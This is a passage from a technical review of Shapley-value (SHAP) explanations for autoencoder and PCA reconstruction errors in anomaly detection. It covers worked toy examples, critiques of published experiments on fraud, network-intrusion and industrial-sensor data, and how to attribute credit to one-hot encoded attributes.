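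The amount of the drug, for example, has a true value of 1 but is reconstructed as 0.01. Three inputs lowered the reconstruction and so contribute to the anomaly: the man's last prescription was only five days earlier, he is 30, and he has no illness on record. The car accident raised the reconstruction, so it offsets the anomaly. Antwarg and colleagues suggest that the accident may make the prescription legitimate. An investigator would probably look at the accident and the five-day gap first.

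The results appear in a table with one block of rows for each badly reconstructed feature. Inputs that contribute to the error are red, inputs that offset it are blue, and darker colours mean larger Shapley values. The same input can contribute to one feature's error and offset another's, and a single score per input would have to merge these effects. For example, the accident offsets the error in the amount but contributes to the errors in the purchase date and the doctor's name.

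The sign rule is poorly suited to the doctor's name in the illustration. The name's true value is 0.84 and its reconstruction is 0.45, so each doctor seems to be represented as a point on a numerical scale. But one doctor can't be "too low" compared with another, and numbering the doctors differently could turn contributing inputs into offsetting ones and vice versa. The rule needs a component whose order is meaningful, such as an amount or a single one-hot column.

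### Leaving a feature out of its own explanation

Antwarg and colleagues leave $x_i$ out of the explanation of $\hat{x}_i$ because they do not want to know how a feature affected its own reconstruction. An autoencoder learns to return its input, so a feature's own value will often influence its reconstruction most, and telling an investigator that a reconstructed amount is high because the input amount was high does not help. But the Shapley values of the remaining inputs no longer have to add up to the difference between the reconstruction and its baseline.

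The order network can't show this, since none of its outputs reads its own input. So change one output to

amount' = 0.4 · amount + 0.6 · dB.

Both normal orders still pass through the network unchanged. For the flagged order, the network now returns 0.4, which is 0.1 below the background average of 0.5. The amount's own Shapley value is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.2, and that of dB is 0.6 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.3. If the analyst hides the +0.2, the explanation shows a drop of 0.3, three times the actual drop of 0.1.

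How the feature is left out also matters. The pseudo-code from 2019 sets the weights that lead out of feature i to zero, so the network behaves as if the feature were always 0. Efficiency then holds for this modified network rather than the original. This does no harm in the example, because the two effects add up and dB still gets −0.3. If the network instead computed amount' = amount · dB, it would still reproduce both normal orders and would return 0 for the flagged one. The full calculation would then give dB the whole difference of −0.5. With the amount's weights at zero, however, the network would return 0 for every order, even a normal large order from B. The Shapley value of dB would then be 0, which would leave the analyst with an unexplained error of 1.

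Taken literally, the pseudo-code also never restores the weights before the next component, so the second explanation would come from a network that has lost two inputs, and the third from one that has lost three. Changing weights fits poorly with the journal abstract, which presents the procedure as a black-box method that needs no knowledge of the network's architecture.

A cleaner way is to treat $x_i$ as known from the start and divide the credit among the other inputs. Their values then satisfy

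$$\sum_{j\neq i}\phi_{ji}=\hat{x}_i-\mathbb{E}_X\big[f_i(x_i,X_{-i})\big],$$

where $f_i$ is the network's i-th output and $X_{-i}$ holds a background record's values for every feature except i. The baseline is now the average reconstruction for background records that have been given this record's own $x_i$. In the additive version of the order network, that baseline is 0.7, and dB's −0.3 is exactly the distance down to 0.4. In the multiplicative version it is 0.5, and dB gets its −0.5 back. The price is a different baseline for every component. An analyst who would rather keep the common baseline can leave $x_i$ in and print its Shapley value on a separate line.

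### A reconstructed value is not its error

The analyst wants to know why a component has a large error, but the Shapley values divide the reconstructed value. The sign rule serves as a translation from one to the other. To see how good a translation it is, hold the true value fixed and differentiate the squared error:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \hat{x}_i}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2=-2\,(x_i-\hat{x}_i).$$

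Changing the reconstructed value x̂_i by a small amount φ changes the error by about −2(x_i − x̂_i)φ, which is positive exactly when the input counts as contributing under the rule. The rule is therefore correct for small changes near the final reconstruction.

It can go wrong for large ones. Suppose a component's true value is 0.6, the network returns 0 for the background record, and two inputs each add 0.5, which takes the reconstruction to 1. Because the reconstruction is too high, both inputs count as contributing. But the error is 0.36 with neither input, 0.01 with one of them and 0.16 with both. Dividing the error itself gives each input

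$$\tfrac12(0.01-0.36)+\tfrac12(0.16-0.01)=-0.10 .$$

Both inputs lowered the error relative to the baseline, and the table would show both in red.

Explaining the reconstructed value also leaves out the true value's effect on the error. In the original order network, amount' equals dB, so the explanation of the reconstructed amount gives −0.5 to dB and 0 to the amount. The component's error is (amount − dB)². Its expected value is 0 when both inputs are unknown, 0.5 when either one is known and 1 when both are, so each input gets 0.5. The large amount therefore contributes as much to the error as the department does, although it contributes nothing to the reconstruction. Antwarg and colleagues' display partly makes up for this by showing the true value beside the reconstructed one.

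Both targets are reasonable. Dividing the reconstructed value shows what made the network return a small amount, while dividing its error shows what made the amount suspicious. Antwarg and colleagues also tried dividing the total error, but kept the component-level version because it connects each badly reconstructed feature to the inputs that affected its reconstruction. The only problem is that a reader may take red to mean "raised the error", which is usually but not always true.

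### Tests with known answers

Antwarg and colleagues first reported computational tests in 2021, in the extended version of their 2019 paper. They used artificial data and two public datasets. In the most direct test, they generated a million records with six features, where the fifth is the sum of the first two and the sixth is the sum of the third and fourth. They then replaced the fifth or sixth feature with a random number between 0 and 1 in 5,000 records. For example, if $X_1$ is 0.35 and $X_2$ is 0.24, $X_5$ should be 0.59 but might be 0.9.

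They set the networks' weights by hand instead of training them, so they knew which inputs each output used. The equation $X_5=X_1+X_2$ can be solved for any of its three variables, and they built a network for each solution. One rebuilds $X_5$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$, another rebuilds $X_1$ from $X_5$ and $X_2$, and the third rebuilds $X_2$ from $X_5$ and $X_1$. An explanation passed if the badly reconstructed feature and the inputs with high Shapley values together made up the right set, here $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_5$.

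All but 7 of the 5,000 anomalies passed in all three networks. In each of the seven, one feature was missing. Antwarg and colleagues traced the misses to the background set, and every anomaly passed when they enlarged it. The features were probably missing because an input's Shapley value in a linear network is its weight times the difference between its value and the background average. An input near the average gets a Shapley value close to zero and drops off the list, even if its weight is large.

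The three networks also show that the error can appear in a feature other than the one someone altered. The network that computes $X_1$ as $X_5-X_2$ reproduces an altered $X_5$ perfectly but gets $X_1$ wrong, so an analyst looking at a list of the largest errors would suspect $X_1$. The combined set includes the altered feature, which is an advantage of explaining the error instead of only reporting it. However, the set is the same for all three networks, so it identifies the broken relation without identifying the altered feature.

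A follow-up used a trained network and 22 binary features. One feature was the logical AND of two others, another was the logical OR of two more, and 16 were unrelated to any other. Antwarg and colleagues altered one of the two dependent features in 15,000 records, and the method found the right set every time. This is better evidence than the hand-built case because the network had to learn the relations, but they were still exact and each involved only three features. In the hand-built test, Antwarg and colleagues did not separate contributing inputs from offsetting ones, so its near-perfect score is no evidence for the sign rule.

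### Noise features and replaced values

On real data nobody knows the right explanation, so Antwarg and colleagues tested whether explanations had the properties that a good one should have. They used a public dataset of European credit-card transactions, with 492 frauds among 284,807 records, and KDD Cup 1999, a dataset of simulated attacks on a military computer network.

One such property is that an explanation should ignore noise. They picked a feature, replaced its values with random ones, trained an autoencoder on the normal records and explained the anomalies with SHAP. Then they did the same with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), an older method that approximates the network around one record with a simple model. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the noise feature's position in the list, so lower is better. They varied the share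 of error to explain from 10% to 90% and tried three rules for choosing the inputs to list. SHAP scored lower than LIME in every setting on both datasets, with p below 0.001.

This result is consistent, but it only shows how the two methods compare. A noise feature is hard to reconstruct from the other features, so it may well have a large reconstruction error and enter the list before any Shapley values are computed. Both methods share that part of the list, so the comparison is fair, but it does not establish how often SHAP selects noise features.

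The remaining test measured whether changing the features identified in the explanation lowered the anomaly score. It replaced the feature with the largest error and the inputs that explained it with either their average values or the values the network had returned. The table gives the mean scores for 400 anomalies.

| Features replaced | Credit card, averages | Credit card, reconstructed values | KDD, averages | KDD, reconstructed values |
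|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | 0.0252 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Largest error only | 0.0197 | 0.0197 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| Chosen with SHAP | 0.0173 | 0.0173 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Chosen with LIME | 0.0189 | 0.0187 | 0.0023 | 0.0004 |
| Chosen at random | 0.0181 | 0.0182 | 0.0017 | 0.0004 |

On the credit-card data, the score fell by 31% with features selected by SHAP and by 28% with features selected at random. It fell less with LIME's selection than with the random one. Antwarg and colleagues report that the difference between SHAP and random selection is statistically significant, but it is small, and most of the fall came from replacing the single worst feature.

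The KDD figures do not fully support the paper's summary, which claims that both kinds of replacement significantly reduced the score on both datasets. With averages, SHAP's replacements raised the score slightly, from 0.0005 to 0.0006, though LIME's and the random replacements raised it far more. With reconstructed values, the score fell to 0.0003 for SHAP and 0.0004 for both alternatives, a difference of one unit in the last reported digit.

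It is also doubtful whether a good explanation should pass this test. The correct explanation for the flagged order includes both the amount and the department. Replacing both with their reconstructed values turns a large order from A into a small order from B, which has the same error of 3. Replacing only the amount gives a small order from A, which is normal. If an anomaly consists of two values that do not fit together, replacing one of them helps, but replacing both may produce the opposite mismatch.

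### A version for time series

Giurgiu and Schumann (2019), in *Additive Explanations for Anomalies Detected from Multivariate Temporal Data*, apply much the same approach to records of many signals over time. Their autoencoder uses gated recurrent units, a type of network layer that reads a sequence step by step. They keep the signals that account for 85% of the error and apply the same sign rule, but say "counteracting" instead of "offsetting". Kernel SHAP takes one number per feature, so they average each signal over time, and the explanation therefore can't show when a signal went wrong.

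Their main change is to choose the background data by influence instead of at random. They estimate how much every other record influenced the network's loss on the record being explained, and use the most influential ones. They therefore compare the record with similar cases instead of with the whole dataset.

One of the two applications was detecting epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity from 500 patients. Each recording had 178 time windows, each treated as a feature, so here the explanation does identify moments in time. At its middle threshold, the detector detected 42% of the seizures and raised no false alarms. In one seizure recording, 26 windows made up about 85% of the error. Only 11 of these counted as contributing after the SHAP step, because the network also reconstructs the other 15 poorly in recordings without a seizure. The method also found four counteracting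 windows, which a ranking by error would not have shown.

This correction is sensible because a component that the network always gets wrong is not evidence of anything. But the worked example does not quite follow the method Giurgiu and Schumann describe. They describe computing Shapley values for the reconstructed signals, whereas the figure for the seizure recording starts from the average reconstruction error and ends at this recording's total error of about 0.67. The figure therefore gives an instance-level explanation, in which the red windows are the ones that raised the total error and the sign rule is not needed.

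The other application was computer storage, with 798 performance measurements from more than 100 installations. In a typical anomaly, between 20 and 95 measurements made up 85% of the error, and the SHAP step cut the number of contributing measurements by 30% to 50%. In one case it left 12, all related to reading, writing and caching, while processor and disk load were classed as counteracting. Giurgiu and Schumann conclude that the installation had a data-transfer problem and was not simply overloaded. They had experts validate some of the detected anomalies but did not compare the explanations with known causes, so it is unclear whether the shorter lists kept the right measurements.

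### Sensors, networks and industrial control since 2025

Recent work on factories and power plants mostly divides a single anomaly score instead of explaining each component. Component-level explanations would probably appeal to the people who run these plants, because each component is a named physical sensor.

Oswal, Shinde and Murli (2025), in *Unveiling anomalies in industrial control systems*, explain attacks on SWaT, a water-treatment plant in Singapore built for security research, which has 51 sensors and actuators. Their autoencoder reads windows of 12 time steps, or 612 numbers, and Kernel SHAP divides each window's anomaly score among those numbers. In an attack on the water-quality sensor AIT-202, that sensor's mean Shapley value was nearly fourteen times the next highest, which belonged to a pump. From this, an operator knows where to look. A component-level explanation would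 also show which other readings led the network to return a value for AIT-202 different from the measured one. Explaining every component this way would take 612 × 612 = 374,544 Shapley values per window, although the 80% rule would presumably remove most of them.

Oswal and colleagues detected 31 of the 41 attacks but discuss only two in detail, and the AIT-202 attack seems to be an easy one. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports results for 24 SWaT attacks with a different attribution method, which also ranked AIT-202 among its top three sensors for this attack. For 10 of the 24 attacks, however, its top three included none of the sensors the attackers had manipulated.

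Other researchers also prefer to explain a single score. *ASTRO* (2026) uses SHAP to divide the final score for an attack window among a plant's sensors, and reports that the credit went to the targeted level sensors and the pumps connected to them. *XAInomaly* (2025) does much the same for mobile network traffic. A strong signal from a neighbouring cell sometimes had a negative Shapley value, because a phone with poor reception can switch to that cell. The signal is an offsetting input in Antwarg and colleagues' sense, except that it offsets the score for the whole record rather than the error of one badly reconstructed feature.

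Knab, Marton and colleagues came closer in *Interpreting Outliers in Time Series Data through Decoding Autoencoder*, a 2024 workshop paper on a car-parts factory. Their detector works on the three numbers in the autoencoder's middle layer, and they can draw a separate heatmap for each number, showing which moments in a force measurement affected it. But in all their experiments they merge the three heatmaps into one, probably because the numbers in a middle layer have no names rather than because three heatmaps would take too long to read.

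Two studies of nuclear reactor signals deal with attacks where the relations between sensors matter most. In a replay attack, the attacker feeds old recordings to the control room, so each signal looks normal by itself. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) divides the reconstruction error of flagged windows among the signals and uses the pattern of Shapley values over time to tell a replay from a faulty sensor or invented data. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025) first uses Shapley values to decide whether someone has injected false data, then analyzes correlations between signals separately to find the falsified sensors. Explaining each reconstructed signal in terms of the others would also show how the signals are linked.

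## Explaining the record's total error

An analyst who wants a single account of a whole record can explain its total reconstruction error. Antwarg and colleagues describe a way to do this, although it is not their main method. After training the autoencoder, they add a layer in which each unit computes the squared error of one component, and a final unit that sums these errors. The extended network outputs a single number, so Kernel SHAP can explain it like any other single-output model. The new layers require no training, but they need both the original record and its reconstruction to compute the errors.

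### The flagged order, column by column

In the order network, the errors of the three components are

$$(\text{amount}-d_B)^2,\qquad (d_A-1+\text{amount})^2,\qquad (d_B-\text{amount})^2 .$$

Each error depends on two columns. We calculated earlier that each of the first error's columns gets 0.5, and the calculation is the same for the other two errors. For example, if we know only that the order is large, the expected error of dA is 0.5, because half of the background orders come from A.

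| Input | Error of amount | Error of dA | Error of dB | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amount | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| dA | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| dB | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last column is the instance-level explanation. The amount gets the largest share because it affects all three errors. Even dA, which the network never uses, gets 0.5 through its own error. The two department columns together get 1.5, the same as the department got earlier as a single player.

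The bottom row lists the component errors, so the table divides the total of 3 in two ways: by the component in which the error appears, and by the input that accounts for it. The rows add up because of additivity. If $e_k$ is the error of component k and e is the total, then

$$\phi_i(e)=\sum_k \phi_i(e_k).$$

This holds for any network, as long as all the calculations use the same value function and background data. The individual terms cannot be recovered from their total alone.

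Explanations of the reconstructed values, which Antwarg and colleagues use in their component-level method, do not add up in this way. Subtracting the reconstruction from the true value causes no difficulty, because subtraction is linear. Squaring the difference does. Suppose the background is a single record with no error, and two inputs change the difference between true and reconstructed value by a and b. The error is then

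$$(a+b)^2=a^2+2ab+b^2 .$$

The term 2ab arises only when both inputs are known, so the Shapley value splits it equally between them. The first input gets a² + ab = a(a + b), and the second gets b(a + b), so each input's share of the error depends on the other input's effect as well as its own. A share can also be negative. If a = 1.5 and b = −0.5, the error is 1, and the shares are 1.5 and −0.5.

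### Ranking components by their errors

A flagged record can also be explained by listing the components with the largest errors, which takes less computation because it needs no Shapley values. When Antwarg and colleagues divided the total error among the inputs, the inputs with the highest Shapley values were usually the features with the largest errors, though they give no figures. They took this agreement as a reason to trust SHAP, but it also suggests that the list would often have been enough.

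The two rankings can differ when an unusual value in one feature spoils the reconstruction of another. The three hand-built networks for the equation $X_5=X_1+X_2$, described earlier, provide an example, since a list of the largest errors would name a different feature for each network. The total error, however, is the same function in all three. For the record with $X_1=0.35$, $X_2=0.24$ and an altered $X_5$ of 0.9, it is

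$$(X_1+X_2-X_5)^2=(-0.31)^2\approx 0.096 .$$

The instance-level explanation must then be the same too. This is an advantage if the analyst cares about the record and not about how the network solved the equation. But the analyst cannot tell from this explanation which input caused the error in which reconstructed field. Three networks that fail in three different fields have identical Shapley values for the total error, so the analyst needs a component-level explanation to tell them apart.

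Those Shapley values do not identify the altered feature either. In normal records, $X_1$ and $X_2$ average 0.5 and $X_5$ averages 1. Under the marginal rule, with a large background of normal records, each feature's share is its average effect on the mismatch multiplied by the final mismatch of −0.31:

- $X_1$ gets −0.31 × (0.35 − 0.5) ≈ 0.047.
- $X_2$ gets −0.31 × (0.24 − 0.5) ≈ 0.081.
- $X_5$ gets −0.31 × (1 − 0.9) = −0.031.

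The altered feature, $X_5$, is the only one with a negative Shapley value. Because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both low, an $X_5$ of 0.9 comes slightly closer to satisfying the equation than the average value of 1 would. The marginal rule compares each feature with its own average, which is the wrong comparison here.

### Exact conditional values for PCA

Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, argues for Shapley values over raw errors using principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler, linear counterpart of the autoencoder. PCA compresses d features into p weighted sums and rebuilds the record from them. If the data are centred so that every feature averages zero, the reconstruction is x̂ = Bx for a fixed matrix B.

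This matrix shows how an error can move to another feature. If we change feature j by δ, the difference between its true and reconstructed values changes by $(1-B_{jj})\delta$, and the same difference for feature i changes by $-B_{ij}\delta$. The diagonal entries of B average p/d. In Takeishi's main test, PCA kept 8 dimensions out of 11, so on average 73% of a change in a feature carried over into that feature's own reconstruction. This left only 27% in the feature's own difference, so another feature could easily show a larger error.

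Takeishi considered retraining PCA for every subset of features, but this would require many models, and it is unclear how many dimensions to keep for a small subset. The alternative was the conditional value function. For most networks one has to estimate the conditional expectation, but for PCA one can calculate it exactly. A probabilistic version of PCA treats the data as normally distributed with covariance

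$$C=WW^{\top}+\sigma^2 I,$$

where the columns of W are the principal components and σ² is the variance of the noise. The calculation has three steps.

1. Given the known values $x_S$, the unknown values are also normally distributed, with mean $m=C_{\bar S S}C_S^{-1}x_S$ and covariance $V=C_{\bar S}-C_{\bar S S}C_S^{-1}C_{S\bar S}$. The subscripts pick out the rows and columns of C for the known features S and the unknown features $\bar S$.
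2. The reconstruction error is a quadratic function of the record, $e(x)=x^{\top}(I-B)x$.
3. The expected value of a quadratic function depends only on the mean and the covariance. If $z_S$ is the record with its unknown values replaced by m, then

$$\mathbb{E}[e(x)\mid x_S]=z_S^{\top}(I-B)z_S+\operatorname{tr}\!\big((I-B)_{\bar S}V\big).$$

The first term is the record's error after filling the gaps with the best guesses. The second is the additional error to expect because the guesses are uncertain. Takeishi divides the result by d, which only rescales it. The value function is exact for this model, but the Shapley values are estimates because Takeishi computes them by sampling orders of arrival.

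The main test used specifications of cars and trucks from 2004, with 300 vehicles for training and 87 for testing. In each of 957 trials, Takeishi replaced one feature of one test vehicle with that feature's highest value in the test set. Takeishi then checked how often each method ranked the altered feature first or among the top three. A second series of trials used the lowest value.

| Replacement | Ranking by | Altered feature first | Altered feature in top three |
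|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | Raw errors | 31.6% | 60.5% |
| Highest value | Shapley values | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Lowest value | Raw errors | 27.1% | 47.1% |
| Lowest value | Shapley values | 48.4% | 71.0% |

In one trial Takeishi altered a vehicle's weight, but the largest error appeared in its engine size. The Shapley values were clearly better in this test, though the top-ranked feature was still the wrong one more than half the time. No method could have scored 100%, because for each feature at least one vehicle already had the highest value, so replacing it with the highest value changed nothing.

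Shapley values with a conditional rule that fits the model exactly do better in the comparison, but Kernel SHAP does not normally compute these values. Kernel SHAP assumes that features are independent. Takeishi sees this as a possible weakness of Antwarg and colleagues' method, because a detector based on reconstruction errors works only when features depend on one another.

Takeishi also compared raw errors and Shapley values on ten public anomaly-detection datasets, where nobody knows which features caused the anomalies. The typical correlation between a feature's error and its Shapley value ranged from 0.76 to 0.98, and was above 0.9 in four datasets. This fits Antwarg and colleagues' observation that the two rankings mostly agree. But each correlation is for a single feature across records, so even a high one does not guarantee that both methods rank the same feature first in a particular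 record.

### A value function for anomaly scores

Takeishi's calculation works only for PCA. It also uses a distribution learned from normal data to guess the missing values of an abnormal record, for which that distribution may be unreliable. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) raise this objection in *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores*. They also object to standard reference values, because they think the replacement for a missing feature should depend on both the record and which of its features are known. Antwarg and colleagues use the same background for every record. Giurgiu and Schumann adapt it to the record but not to the set of known features.

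Takeishi and Kawahara propose to fill in the unknown features with whatever nearby values make the record look most normal:

$$v(S)=\min_{y}\; e(y)\quad\text{subject to } y_S=x_S \text{ and } y \text{ close to } x .$$

The value v(S) then measures how much of the anomaly is unavoidable given the known features. Take the flagged order, with the two attributes as players. If we know only that the order is large, we can choose department B, so v(amount) = 0. If we know only that it comes from department A, we can choose a small amount, so v(department) is also 0. The whole error of 3 appears when both are known, as under the conditional rule.

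The rule also changes the result for the altered record with $X_5=0.9$. Any two of the three values are compatible with some third value, so v(S) is 0 until all three are known, provided "close" is broad enough to allow these replacements. Each feature then gets a third of the error, about 0.032, and the altered feature no longer has a negative value. The explanation still does not identify the altered feature, but this can't be determined from the three numbers alone.

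Under this definition, Shapley values cannot be negative. Fixing one more feature leaves fewer records to choose from, so the minimum cannot fall and no marginal contribution can be negative. This avoids a difficulty Takeishi noted in 2019, that a negative share of a reconstruction error is hard to interpret because the error itself is never negative.

Solving a separate minimisation for every subset is impractical for more than about ten features, so Takeishi and Kawahara make two simplifications. They replace the limit on distance with a penalty for moving away from the original values. They then solve the minimisation only for the empty set and for each feature alone, and combine these solutions to approximate those for larger sets. On a dataset with nine features, these changes cut the time to explain one reconstruction error from 398 seconds to 15. Because the result is approximate,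 the guarantee against negative values no longer holds.

To test the method, they altered one feature in normal records from six datasets and measured the mean reciprocal rank of that feature. Higher scores are better, and a score of 1 means the altered feature always ranked first. The table shows the scores for explanations of a variational autoencoder's reconstruction error. One version of Kernel SHAP uses eight cluster centres as background data, and the other uses the eight training records nearest to the record being explained.

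| Dataset (features) | Raw errors | Kernel SHAP, cluster centres | Kernel SHAP, nearest records | Takeishi and Kawahara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid (6) | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| BreastW (9) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| U2R (10) | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Lympho (59) | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| Musk (166) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Arrhythmia (274) | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

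The plain list of errors beats Kernel SHAP with cluster centres on every dataset, and it roughly matches or beats the specially designed method on four of the six. Takeishi and Kawahara call this reassuring, since practitioners have long relied on such lists. But it is hard to reconcile with the results for cars, where raw errors did much worse than Shapley values. One possible reason for the difference is that PCA kept most of the dimensions in the car data and so copied much of each altered value into the reconstruction, whereas a network with a narrower middle layer would leave more of the change in the altered feature's own error.

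Lympho is the only one of the six datasets with one-hot columns. A random ranking of its 59 features would score about 0.08, and neither version of Kernel SHAP did better. The test started from only six normal records, however, so it is not strong evidence about one-hot data in general.

The new value function has a clearer advantage when the score is not a sum of component errors. Takeishi and Kawahara also explained the scores of a Gaussian mixture model, which measures how improbable a record is under a combination of normal distributions. On the Musk data, scoring each feature separately gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.08, compared with 0.97 for their method. Some detectors cannot score features separately.

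Takeishi and Kawahara had no correct answers for real anomalies, so they substituted the feature that mattered most to a classifier trained on labelled data. Their method of explaining the autoencoder's error scored 0.87 on Thyroid and 0.66 on U2R, about the same as raw errors (0.87 and 0.64). Both failed on Musk, scoring 0.10 and 0.06. These figures are less informative than the tests with altered values because the classifier may rely on the wrong feature. No method was best in every case, and they recommend using several together.

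### Using the values to choose features

Explanations of the total error can also help build a better detector. In *Utilizing XAI Technique to Improve Autoencoder Based Model for Computer Network Anomaly*, Roshan and Zafar (2021) trained an autoencoder on normal network traffic described by 78 features. They used Kernel SHAP, with 200 normal records as the background, to divide the reconstruction errors of a sample of attack records among the features. They kept the 30 features that contributed most across the sample and trained a new autoencoder on them, again using only normal traffic.

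The average background error was 0.025. For one attack record with an error of 0.731, the Shapley values added up to about 0.71, the difference between the two errors. For a normal record with an error of 0.01, they added up to −0.015, because that record was easier to reconstruct than the average one.

Roshan and Zafar tested the new network on 97,718 normal records and 40,000 records from attacks that flood a server with traffic. They compared it with the original network and with one that used the 39 features left after removing those highly correlated with others. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack record has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal record.

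| Features in the network | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 78 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.819 |
| 39, by correlation | 0.82 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.843 |
| 30, by Shapley values | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.969 |

All three networks found nearly every attack, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The precision and recall figures imply roughly 32,000 false alarms for the original network and 8,000 for the one with 30 features. Even with the 30-feature network, one in six flagged records was normal traffic.

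These 2021 results probably overstate how well the method would work against a new attack. Roshan and Zafar describe the selection as unsupervised because the autoencoder is trained without labels, but they had to know which records were attacks to explain them. Their training file contained only normal traffic, so the attacks they explained seem to have been of the same kind as those they used for testing. They also chose each network's alarm threshold using the test data, which affects every figure in the table except the AUC.

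They also did not try keeping the 30 features with the largest average raw errors. The experiment therefore shows that using known attacks to choose features can improve this detector, but not that the choice requires Shapley values. They cite Takeishi's conditional value function as their basis, but standard Kernel SHAP with a fixed background applies the marginal rule.

### Averages and descriptions of whole groups

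Roshan and Zafar's selection uses Shapley values to describe many records at once. Each record's values add up to its error minus a baseline that is the same for all records, so the average values over a group add up to the group's mean error minus that baseline. Positive and negative values can cancel when averaged, as they can across outputs.

Even without cancellation, an average can hide what the anomalies have in common. The order network also flags small orders from B, which have the same total error of 3 as large orders from A. Both kinds of order have the same Shapley values: 1.5 for amount, 0.5 for dA and 1 for dB. Averaging over all the flagged orders gives the same values again, which show that amount and department both matter, but not that the anomalies are large orders from A and small orders from B.

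Davidson, Kennedy and Ravi (2025), in *CXAD*, argue that anomaly detection needs explanations of the whole outlier group. People often use detectors to decide whose behaviour to investigate or police, so the public and policy-makers, as well as the individuals affected, have an interest in knowing what a detector treats as normal. Explanations of single records do not show this. They also argue that most methods explain why a record belongs to a category, while a detector selects outliers because they differ from the normal records. They therefore look for contrasts between the two groups.

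Davidson and colleagues define the task in three ways. For the first two, contrastive and strongly contrastive explanations, they give exact algorithms that run in linear or polynomial time. The third allows several explanations at once, for data with many types of anomaly, and they prove that this version is computationally intractable. The flagged orders are a small example of why one might need it, since no single combination of amount and department describes both kinds. Davidson and colleagues tested the approach on images of faces, examples of hate speech and COMPAS, a dataset often used in fairness research, because their correct explanations are clear or well known.

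The idea of describing anomalies as a group is older. *Explaining Anomalies in Groups with Characterizing Subspace Rules* (2017) looks for combinations of features and values that make a set of anomalies stand out. It also covers cases where the detector is secret or proprietary and returns only labels. *Coverage-based Outlier Explanation* (Wu, Akoglu and Davidson, 2019) starts from data already divided into outliers and normal records, and searches for descriptions that a policy-maker could understand.

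The objection about categories is weaker against the Shapley values in this section, because their baseline is the average error of the background data, so they already compare the record with normal ones. The objection about single records is stronger, and averaging does not fully answer it. But a group description cannot replace the explanation of a single record. An auditor deciding about one journal entry needs to know what is odd about that entry, and a group description helps only if the entry fits it.

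## Grouping encoded columns into attributes

In the explanation of the flagged order's total error, column dB has a Shapley value of 1 and column dA has 0.5. The order came from department A, so an auditor who read these values as the importance of each department would think that department B mattered more than the department that placed the order. The values are correct, but dB is 0 in this order and 1 in half of the background, so its Shapley value measures the effect of the order *not* coming from B.

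This matters little with two departments, but with 400, each background record from another department can add some credit to that department's column, so the credit for one field is spread over hundreds of small positive and negative numbers.

An analyst can get a single value for each attribute in two ways. One is to calculate a Shapley value for each column and add up the values within each attribute. The other is to treat an attribute's columns as a joint player, so that they are known or unknown together and receive one Shapley value. Both methods give the department 1.5 for the flagged order, but their results can differ in other cases.

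### Adding up columns or joining them

Dividends show where the difference comes from. The Shapley value splits a dividend $c_T$ equally among the columns in T, so summing the column values over a group G gives G the share |T∩G|/|T| of that dividend.

Joint players change the game. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, define this "quotient game" by letting a set of groups obtain whatever all their members obtain together. The dividend $c_T$ now arises once every group with a member in T is present. Those groups are interchangeable, so they share it equally, however many columns each of them has in T. If T touches $m_T$ groups, the two totals are

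$$\phi_G^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{T}\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|}\,c_T,\qquad \phi_G^{\text{joint}}=\sum_{T\cap G\neq\varnothing}\frac{c_T}{m_T}.$$

A dividend contributes the same amount to both sums if T lies inside one group or contains the same number of columns from each group it overlaps. This holds for any pair of columns, so the sums can differ only if three or more columns have a joint effect that no smaller set of them has. Under the marginal rule, every dividend in the flagged order's total error belongs to a single column, so both sums equal 1.5.

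The two methods give different results if we replace the error with an alarm that returns 1 when amount, dA and dB all match the flagged order, and 0 otherwise. The background is a single small order from B, which differs from the flagged order in every column, so the alarm stays at 0 until all three columns are known. The only nonzero dividend is therefore 1, on the set of all three columns, and each column gets 1/3. Adding up the column values gives the department 2/3 and the amount 1/3, while treating each attribute as a joint player gives them 1/2 each. The department gets more in the sum only because one-hot coding gives it two columns.

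Under the marginal rule, having 400 categories instead of a few doesn't increase a field's total attribution, because two records from different departments differ in exactly two department columns, however many departments there are. Columns that agree in both records have no effect. A field coded as 30 measurements can get a larger total. If all 30 differ from the background and the alarm requires all of them as well as the amount, adding up their Shapley values gives the field 30/31.

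The conditional rule can shift credit the other way, from the department to the amount. Knowing either dA or dB is enough to know the department, so the flagged order's error of 3 appears as soon as we know the amount and one department column. In a random order of the three columns, the amount comes after at least one department column two times out of three, and it then gets the whole 3. Its value is therefore 2, which leaves 1 for the department. If we treat the two department columns as one player, the amount and the department get 1.5 each. The coding again changes the result, here because two columns give the department two chances to come before the amount.

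### Orders from two departments

Treating the columns separately also means the network processes records that can't exist. When we know only dA, the marginal rule takes dA = 1 from the flagged order and everything else from a background record. If that record is the large order from B, the hybrid is (1; 1, 1), an order from both departments. If we know only dB, the same background record produces (1; 0, 0), an order from no department.

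The order network returns an answer for these inputs anyway. It reconstructs (1; 1, 1) as (1; 0, 1), with an error of 1, and (1; 0, 0) as (0; 0, 1), with an error of 2. The other background record causes no error in either case, so averaging over the two records gives v(dA) = 0.5 and v(dB) = 1. So when dA or dB is added first, all of its credit comes from impossible orders.

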